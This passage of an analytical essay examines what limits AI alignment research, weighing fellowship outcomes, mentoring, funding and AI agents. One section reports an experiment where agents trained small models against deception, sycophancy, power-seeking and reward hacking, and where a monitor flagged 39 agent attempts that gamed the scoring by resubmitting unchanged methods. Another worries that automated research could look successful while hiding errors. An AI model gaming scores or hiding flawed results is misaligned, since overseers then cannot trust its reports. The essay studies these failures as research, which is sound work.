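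Later figures from MATS suggest the upper part of this range. In its summer 2026 announcement, MATS said about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Its autumn announcement gave 80% again, but only for alumni who had finished before 2025. If 80% also applied to the first four cohorts, about 82% of the people who didn't answer the 2024 survey would have had to stay in the field, slightly more than among those who did. That would be surprising if people who left were less likely to reply. But the MATS and survey figures could also differ because AI safety and security include more jobs than alignment research, and because some alumni may have found work after 2024.

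MATS reported 75% for all alumni from before 2026. If the rate for older alumni was still 80% at that point, the rate for the two cohorts that finished in 2025 would be about 67%. Some of the 2025 alumni may still have been looking for a job, or the rate for older alumni may have fallen. Comparing cohorts at the same length of time after they finished, as with publications, would show which happened.

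Clay also estimated from online profiles that around 80% of alumni across the nine fellowships were still in AI safety. Using profiles avoids much of the nonresponse problem in surveys, because people who wouldn't answer a questionnaire may still list their job online. But Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work, extracted the data partly with AI tools, and judged each case by eye. Including current fellows may also have raised the rate. Clay described the results as directional, and they suggest that most alumni stayed but don't establish a precise rate.

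### The 2025 survey and its faulty column

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, about 28% of the 446 people it had counted by the end of that year. In its summary, MATS reported that 50% to 80% or more of alumni worked at AI safety nonprofits or companies, depending on the cohort. If 80% of respondents did, the share among all alumni could still be anywhere from 22% to 94%. MATS recommends treating the survey as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

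The detailed results cover 106 of the respondents, and the column for frontier labs can't be right. It puts the share working at these labs at 50% to 100%, depending on the cohort. Weighted by number of respondents, the average is 81%, compared with 95% for AI safety organisations, so at least three quarters of respondents would have had to belong to both categories. The frontier-lab figure for the summer 2025 extension group is 100%, although its 18 members had only just finished the main programme or were still in it. The written summary doesn't mention lab hiring on this scale. The frontier-lab figures are too unreliable to use, and the 95% is also somewhat doubtful because it is well above the range in the summary.

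In the same table, the share of alumni who had received funding after MATS falls from 90% for the summer 2023 cohort to about 20% for summer 2025. Earlier cohorts had more time to win grants. Fellows in the spring 2024 extension also generally had to secure independent funding before they could take part, and all four respondents from that group reported funding. The fall therefore probably doesn't mean that funders lost interest.

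MATS also asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Increased research or technical skill received 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Skill was the most common single answer, although MATS's summary puts connections and the résumé ahead of it. The other three answers, which concern being noticed and trusted by employers, together outnumber skill by 75 to 32.

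That difference affects how much labor the programme added. Better skills make a person more productive wherever they work, whereas a better résumé may only help one candidate get a job that another would have done equally well, which is the replacement problem Thomas-Walters raised. But references can also add labor if they persuade an employer to fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, which is more plausible given Kidd's account of employers with money and no suitable applicants.

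### Figures from other programmes

Anthropic's fellowship is an unusually direct route into a job. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on safety. When recruiting for its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic had said over 40% of earlier fellows received full-time offers. A later posting gave a range of 25% to 50%. These figures are compatible, since some people decline offers and the rate varies by cohort.

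The contrast with MATS's spring 2024 extension is large, but doesn't by itself show that the job market improved. Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in a full-time job there, and its own staff supervise them for four months, so the fellowship is partly a long job interview. Fellows at other programmes whose mentors aren't hiring have no similar opportunity.

Constellation reports that over 80% of the first Astra cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at places including Redwood Research, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Constellation expects many fellows to join organisations that take part in the programme, so employers again help to train the people they hire. Aryan Bhatt, a member of the first cohort, joined Redwood after working with a mentor there and now runs a team.

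Other programmes publish examples instead of rates. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 alumni who work on risks from advanced AI, out of more than 200 fellows. A selected list like this can show that some fellows did well, but not how the other 170 or more did. It also needs regular updating. ERA's list places one alumna at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but according to her profile on the same page, she has moved to Microsoft.

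### What employers wanted alumni to do

The figures suggest that most alumni stayed in AI safety. This supports the view that employers and funders wanted more people, at least at the standard the fellowships set. But an employer may want an alumnus mainly for engineering skill, so the figures don't show that alumni made progress on the hardest problems.

Kidd divides researchers into three types. Connectors turn theory into new research agendas, iterators develop existing agendas through experiments, and amplifiers help other people do more, usually as managers. He said that most people in AI safety are iterators and that most future hiring will be for them too. He said of connectors that "no one is hiring these people", because the good ones are already well known and often lead organisations. He expected amplifiers to be most in demand within a year or two, as AI coding tools reduce the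 technical skill that research requires.

In the earlier model, an employer gains from hiring another researcher as long as labor limits output. Strong demand for iterators therefore suggests that newcomers had not exhausted the checkable problems in subfields with established experiments, or at least that employers believed useful work remained. But both explanations predict this demand in a subfield where such problems are plentiful.

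The low demand for connectors is harder to interpret. Kidd's explanation, that good ones rarely need to look for a job, is consistent with a severe shortage. But employers may also hesitate to hire someone whose ideas they can't evaluate. One way to tell the difference would be to show hiring managers a new researcher's agenda without identifying the author, and see whether they agree on its quality. Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers disagreed, which suggests that hiring managers often would too.

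A lab could hire 20 alumni, assign 16 to monitoring tools and ask four to look for hidden goals. Retention would be 100% even if the four never confirmed a result. It would be more informative to count the alumni still working on each problem after several years and record what others had confirmed or adopted from their work.

### Moves to capabilities work

Few alumni appear to have moved directly into capabilities work. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of the people in the dataset, or about 30, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of them may have worked in areas such as policy or security, so the share working on capabilities could be smaller.

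The low figure slightly favors the labor explanation, but motivation could also account for it. Programmes select people who care about the risks from AI, and some will refuse capabilities work whatever it pays. A commenter on *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by the researcher Richard Ngo, thought a capabilities job would probably pay ten times as much as their current work, but wrote that they would rather not die.

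The distinction between safety and capabilities fellowships is also becoming less clear. Anthropic has added tracks in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems, and USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists both for the cohort that starts in January 2027. Projects on the reinforcement-learning track may include building training tasks to make Claude models more capable, as well as tasks related to safety. Future placement figures will be useful only if Anthropic reports each track separately.

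Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a more basic objection to counting jobs on safety teams as alignment work. In *What just happened?* he argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much to make AI systems more capable over the past decade. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike worked on it as a step towards supervising more advanced systems.

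RLHF also made language models much better products. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with RLHF to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from good examples. Ngo concludes that RLHF was important to the success of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues. The researcher Beth Barnes told Ngo that the comparison with GPT-3 was probably misleading, because InstructGPT had been trained on the raters' own preferences.

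The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, identified in the discussion only as Sam, replied. Sam accepted many of Ngo's examples but thought the effect almost inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures and fixing them makes the products worth more. Sam's main objection was that Ngo had not weighed this harm against the benefits. Sam argued that without earlier alignment work, current systems might do far more damage or reason in ways that people can't read. Sam also thought intelligence still mattered much more than alignment in competition between AI companies.

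Ngo answered that nobody can reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise. He agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but thought most of this was luck. Sam's request for a comparison is reasonable because a policy can speed up AI and still make it safer overall. But Ngo has good reason to doubt such comparisons, since people who chose to work at a lab will find it easier to imagine worse alternatives.

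Their disagreement makes it harder to treat adoption as evidence that a result is valid. By that measure RLHF is one of the most successful results in alignment research, because every major lab adopted some form of it. But companies had commercial reasons to adopt it whether or not it reduced the dangers of more advanced systems. They could have commercial reasons to adopt better tests too. Ngo expects the next major bottleneck in capabilities to be methods for grading tasks that nobody can currently verify. If so, making alignment problems checkable would also help companies train more powerful models, and even companies that cared little about alignment would have reason to hire alumni for that work.

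### Who left, and from which subfields

The overall retention rate can hide the losses that the checkability explanation predicts. If a fifth of fellows worked on hard-to-check problems and all of them left, retention would still be 80% if everyone else stayed.

Retention rates also miss changes of subfield. Suppose 100 alumni start out half in theory and half in evaluations, and 40 from each group stay in the field. Retention is 80%, and it is still 80% if 30 of the 40 remaining theorists move to evaluations, leaving only 10 in theory. Clay counted only four direct links between MATS and Talos, an AI governance fellowship, which suggests that few people switched from technical work to governance by that route. But most people who switch probably do so by changing jobs, which such a count would miss.

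The experience of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague fits Wentworth's argument that people leave when they have little to show. The group studies, among other things, how agents can be composed of other agents. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, a member recalled that in early 2023 the group had seen several easy ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their reasoning. The group didn't publish these ideas and continued with theory. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money, and the member thought developing the ideas might have made it larger and better known.

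This is only one case, and the member blamed the lack of credit for restraint more than the difficulty of checking theory. The group's funding has increased since 2026, and the group is now growing fairly quickly. If its results became no easier to check, lack of money probably limited the group more than the difficulty of checking them did.

MATS could test Wentworth's argument largely with records it already has. If 60 of the roughly 300 fellows who finished before 2025 had worked on hard-to-check problems, and overall retention was 80%, a comparison with the other 240 could reliably detect a gap in retention of about 16 percentage points. The earlier illustration of his argument implies a far larger gap. MATS would need to classify fellows by their original projects, because their current jobs already reflect any move to easier problems. It should also count fellows who left AI safety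 separately from those who stayed but changed subfield.

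## Testing mentors, jobs, money and AI labor as rival explanations

Most alumni stayed in AI safety, yet employers with money to spend still rejected many candidates. A shortage of experienced mentors, paid jobs or funding may therefore have held alignment research back, rather than a lack of researchers or checkable problems. AI agents complicate the test further because they have done some of the research since about 2025.

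### Mentors

As MATS grew, the number of fellows per mentor fell from 4.0 to 1.2 in three years. If willing mentors had been scarce, each would have had to take more fellows. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) gives the number of mentors for summer 2025, and MATS gives the number for summer 2026.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Mentor applicants accepted |
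|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | – | – | 100% |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 | nearly all |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 | – |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 | 44% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | about half |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | – | – | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | – |

Two rows are uncertain. For winter 2023-24, MATS also listed 23 mentors by name, which would make the ratio 2.7. The figure of 77 fellows for winter 2024-25 is an early count, and MATS later put that cohort at 80 to 90.

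A low acceptance rate doesn't mean that the rejected mentors were unsuitable. For winter 2024-25, MATS asked 12 advisers to rate prospective mentors from 1 to 10. It generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and added some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. MATS chose these thresholds partly to reach its target of 80 fellows, so with more places it would have accepted more mentors. It narrowly missed the target because some mentors took fewer fellows than it offered them, and it struggled to add more mentors late.

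Willing mentors were also available in a subject where results are often hard to check. The "agency" track, which covered agent foundations, cooperative AI and related theory, attracted 15 mentor applicants. MATS accepted six (40%), close to the overall rate, and assigned them 10 of the 77 fellows. It accepted 29% of mentor applicants in interpretability and 61% in oversight and control. A lack of willing mentors therefore doesn't explain why so few fellows worked on agency that winter. The advisers' preferences might explain it, since only one of the 12 worked on agent foundations, although MATS gave extra attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas.

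### Why the number of mentors can be misleading

Experienced mentors' time can be scarce even when there are few fellows per mentor. In summer 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations shared one very large stream. Each project had a primary mentor who made the main decisions, and some had co-mentors who came to meetings as needed. If the total of 100 mentors includes these co-mentors, the ratio of fellows to mentors fell partly because MATS counted people who gave little time.

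Fellows also cluster around a few mentors. In winter 2024-25 the average mentor had two fellows, but the median fellow shared a mentor with two others. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows, close to a tenth of everyone who has been through MATS. Several new mentors might not make up for the loss of one like him.

According to MATS's review of summer 2023, mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss technical work with fellows. In summer 2026 MATS told fellows to expect at least one hour a week. These figures are too rough to measure a trend, but they don't suggest that mentoring time per fellow tripled along with the number of mentors per fellow.

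Mentoring more fellows also leaves mentors less time for other work. In MATS's winter 2023-24 survey, 95% of mentors said another fellow would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other fellows. MATS tried to ease this pressure with research managers. The median fellow said research managers increased what they accomplished by 10%, but also credited them with only ten extra productive hours over ten weeks, or 2.5% at 40 hours a week. These estimates are too far apart to establish how well a research manager can replace a mentor's time.

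Comparing the same mentor across cohorts would be more informative. If experienced mentors' time is scarce, fellows should each produce fewer validated results when their mentor has five fellows than when the same mentor has two. Research managers already meet most fellows and mentors every week, so they could record how much time each fellow gets with their mentor.

### Jobs and money

If jobs were the limit, the number of able candidates would grow faster than the number of people doing the work. Kidd described something like this in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He wrote that mentor applications to MATS were growing 1.5-fold a year and fellow applications even faster, but the number of deployed researchers only 1.25-fold. Over four years, these rates would multiply mentor applications by 5.1 and researchers by 2.4.

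MATS's records support the claim about fellows. Applications for its summer cohort grew 1.7-fold a year from 2023 to 2026, but 1.4-fold a year since 2024. The 1.25-fold figure is less certain. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that it came from McAleese's count, which misses many academics. Applications can also grow faster than the number of able people, especially since MATS had recently begun to advertise.

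Kidd thought the gap came from employers' high standards and a lack of founders. A commenter on his post said that anyone who only wanted the field to grow could join Anthropic, DeepMind or FAR.AI, which could hire a great many people, though the commenter thought this would often do harm. If these employers did have that much room, then jobs existed but few candidates met the standard for them.

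Money limited the size of MATS. In a late 2024 appeal for donations, Kidd wrote that MATS would like to include more of the mentors and fellows who were interested, at $35,000 per fellow. At that price, the 143 extra fellows that mentors had asked for that winter would have cost about $5 million. To take them all, MATS would also have had to accept mentors whom its advisers had rated lower.

Funding is probably tighter at nonprofits than at frontier labs. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the labs pay safety researchers as much as other staff, and guessed that a junior engineer would earn about $350,000. He thought research scientists at FAR.AI earned up to about $170,000, though that might have risen. A shortage of money would therefore most harm subfields that depend on nonprofits, such as the mathematical work of the Alignment Research Center. If those are also the subfields where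 results are hardest to check, researchers who ignored funding could mistake a lack of money for a lack of checkable problems.

### Whether employers want juniors or seniors

For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS staff interviewed 31 researchers, leaders and funders in early 2024. Safety teams at frontier labs had large backlogs of experiments and wanted experienced iterators to run them. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. Smaller organisations were generally short of money.

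In the comments, one of the report's authors wrote that many interviewees had wanted about 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. The author thought each agenda could probably absorb more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers and, less importantly, enough money. Another commenter, from Anthropic's interpretability team, said manager was the most important role the team was hiring for and expected a shortage of them to limit the team's growth.

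The backlog is good evidence that the labs still had useful experiments to run in 2024. It is weaker evidence that they had plenty of checkable problems, because a team can plan many experiments that would not answer its main question. For example, researchers ran many experiments on sparse autoencoders before anyone tested thoroughly whether the method was useful.

A shortage of managers can look the same as a shortage of checkable problems. If a subfield has ten managers who can each supervise six researchers, only 60 researchers can work productively. Growing from 50 researchers to 100 therefore raises output by only 20%. That is an elasticity of 0.26, the same as in the earlier example where a subfield ran out of checkable problems.

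By late 2025, a lack of supervisors had become the main complaint of the employers John Teichman interviewed for MATS. Each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors before quality suffered, so organisations tried to hire people who needed little supervision. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get internal approval for new posts.

Interviewees expected demand for juniors in technical jobs to fall within two to five years as AI took over more of their work. Most of the technical organisations thought connectors would become more valuable within two years. Soon afterwards, Kidd predicted that amplifiers would be in greatest demand. These forecasts deserve caution, because MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 report held up. One reader of that report also compared asking existing organisations about connectors to asking a company how many chief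 executives it wants.

A shortage of senior researchers is still a shortage of labor, but fellowships relieve it slowly. Fellows take up senior researchers' time now and can supervise others only years later. Some already have. Jesse Hoogland, a MATS alumnus, was mentoring there by winter 2023-24. If supervision is the main limit, output should rise in every subfield as the fellows of 2022 and 2023 become senior. If the main limit is a shortage of checkable problems, the new supervisors will help only in subfields where such problems remain.

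### Computing budgets

Most fellows had more than enough computing power until recently. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that most spent far less than their $12,000 compute budget, and that MATS sometimes found extra money for the few who needed more. Larger budgets would probably not have increased output much then.

MATS has since raised the maximum computing budget on technical tracks from about $4,300 a month in its summer 2026 offer to $16,000 a month in its winter 2027 offer. AI agents are a likely reason, since they can run experiments day and night. Fellows have to justify what they spend, so MATS should be able to tell whether computing has begun to limit their research. If most fellows still spend much less than they could, the larger budgets will not explain a rise in output.

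### How AI agents affect the count

AI tools can raise a fellowship's output without adding people. Kidd said researchers now have to use AI all the time at work, and some teams at frontier labs told Teichman that their way of working had completely changed in three years. If a subfield gains 50% more researchers and AI lets each of them produce 60% more, its output grows to 2.4 times what it was. Crediting the whole rise to the new researchers would give an elasticity of ln(2.4) / ln(1.5), or about 2.2, when the true figure is 1.

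Correcting for this is hard because AI helps some people more than others. Teichman heard that senior engineers used coding agents much more effectively because they noticed when the code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite. A correction that assumed equal gains would therefore be wrong for both groups, and a count of papers would miss the time spent fixing mistakes.

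AI agents are also a second influx of labor, potentially a much larger one. Kidd said that most of the field's money and people now support a strategy of using AI systems to speed up alignment research. In one respect this influx is better evidence than the fellowships, because experimenters can decide how many agents to assign to each problem, whereas fellows and mentors choose one another.

### An experiment on ten measurable failures

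In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested what AI labor can do when success is easy to measure. They asked AI agents to reduce ten failures in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, power-seeking, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

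For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. It then shared the score and code so the other agents could build on them. The rules banned training on benchmark data or answers from stronger models.

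Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each. This measure favors methods that make similar progress on every benchmark. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another would score 32%, below the ordinary average of 40%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

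For each of the ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced bad behaviour in almost every audit with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's general abilities.

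This comparison reflects how much labor the agents could supply as well as how good their ideas were. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, so all 30 ideas took at most 240 hours. Five agents working for 48 hours also put in 240 hours, but they worked on a single failure and got constant feedback, which the researchers did not. At the prices in the paper, the agents' hours cost about $960 and the researchers' hours $36,000, before the cost of running experiments. A MATS fellow's winter 2027 budget could pay the AI fees for about 16 such searches a month.

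Luck also raised the agents' result, which was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. The tests on unseen benchmarks don't have this problem, because they weren't used to rank the agents' methods. Cheating seems to have had little effect, since the team excluded the 39 of 1,601 attempts that a monitor flagged. Most of these were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

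In a separate trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten failures, while the released model scored 72%. The result is impressive for so few examples. But the agent had been working to raise the model's score on this audit, so the trial is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

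### What the agents needed

Extra labor clearly helped with these failures. The labor explanation predicts this, but so does the checkability explanation, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks.

The experiment offers some evidence that mentoring isn't what limits this kind of work. The team started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both sets did about equally well. If a lack of direction from experienced people had been holding the agents back, the human ideas should have helped. But a written idea provides much less guidance than weekly supervision, and human fellows may need more guidance than agents that can try 150 methods.

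Good measures mattered more. When the agents worked to improve only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to other tests. More agent-hours would probably not have solved this, because the agents would have kept working toward too narrow a target. Someone first had to assemble several benchmarks that measured the failure in different ways. This supports the checkability explanation even for failures that are comparatively easy to measure.

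### Problems without a measure

The experiment did not test whether more labor helps when no good measure exists. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to improve if a failure were too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. Researchers could measure these, but each attempt would take far longer than half an hour of training, which would slow progress.

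In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that automated research could look successful when it isn't. They argue that even if AI agents don't sabotage the research and it doesn't obviously fail, it could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, because much of it depends on judgments that are hard to supervise. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was aligned. The low agreement between experienced researchers in *TASTE* makes this more plausible.

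If Bowkis and colleagues are right, adding agents to a hard-to-check subfield could produce many more papers and greater confidence without more validated results. Experimenters could test this by planting hidden behaviours in a set of models, asking agents to find them, and then doubling the agent-hours. Neither the agents nor the people judging their reports would know the answers. If the reports became more accurate, the extra labor would have helped even though the judges had no answer key. If they only became more convincing, that would support the checkability explanation.

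### A procedure for separating the constraints

A study of the fellowships could separate these explanations in four steps:

1. Group subfields by how easily judges could check their results before the influx. Within each group, separate subfields where fellows get many hours with experienced mentors from those where they get few.
2. Compare cohorts from before AI agents were common, such as those of 2023 and 2024, with cohorts from 2026 onwards. Count validated results per fellow two years after each cohort began, and leave out 2025, when working methods were changing quickly.
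3. For each subfield, record funding, paid posts, unfilled vacancies, computing use and agent-hours. Mentors and AI may get the credit for a change that money caused if these records are missing.
4. Where possible, compare fellows who had the same mentor in the same cohort but used agents to different degrees. A lottery for extra computing would be better still, because the keenest fellows may otherwise use agents most.

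If experienced mentors were the main limit on alignment research, fellows who got more time with them should have produced more, whether or not results in their subfield were easy to check. If jobs or money were the limit, subfields with few funded posts should have lagged, even those with good mentors and clear tests. If labor were the limit, AI agents should have raised output in hard-to-check subfields as well as easy-to-check ones. If output rose only in the easy-to-check subfields, and better mentoring and funding made no difference in the others, the most likely limit would be a shortage of checkable problems.

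Agents could also change which constraint matters. If senior judgment becomes more valuable as agents take over routine work, the gap between well-mentored and poorly mentored subfields should widen. The summer 2026 fellows will reach the two-year mark in mid-2028. By then almost every new fellow may use agents, so comparing their work with research done without agents will require good records from the earlier cohorts.
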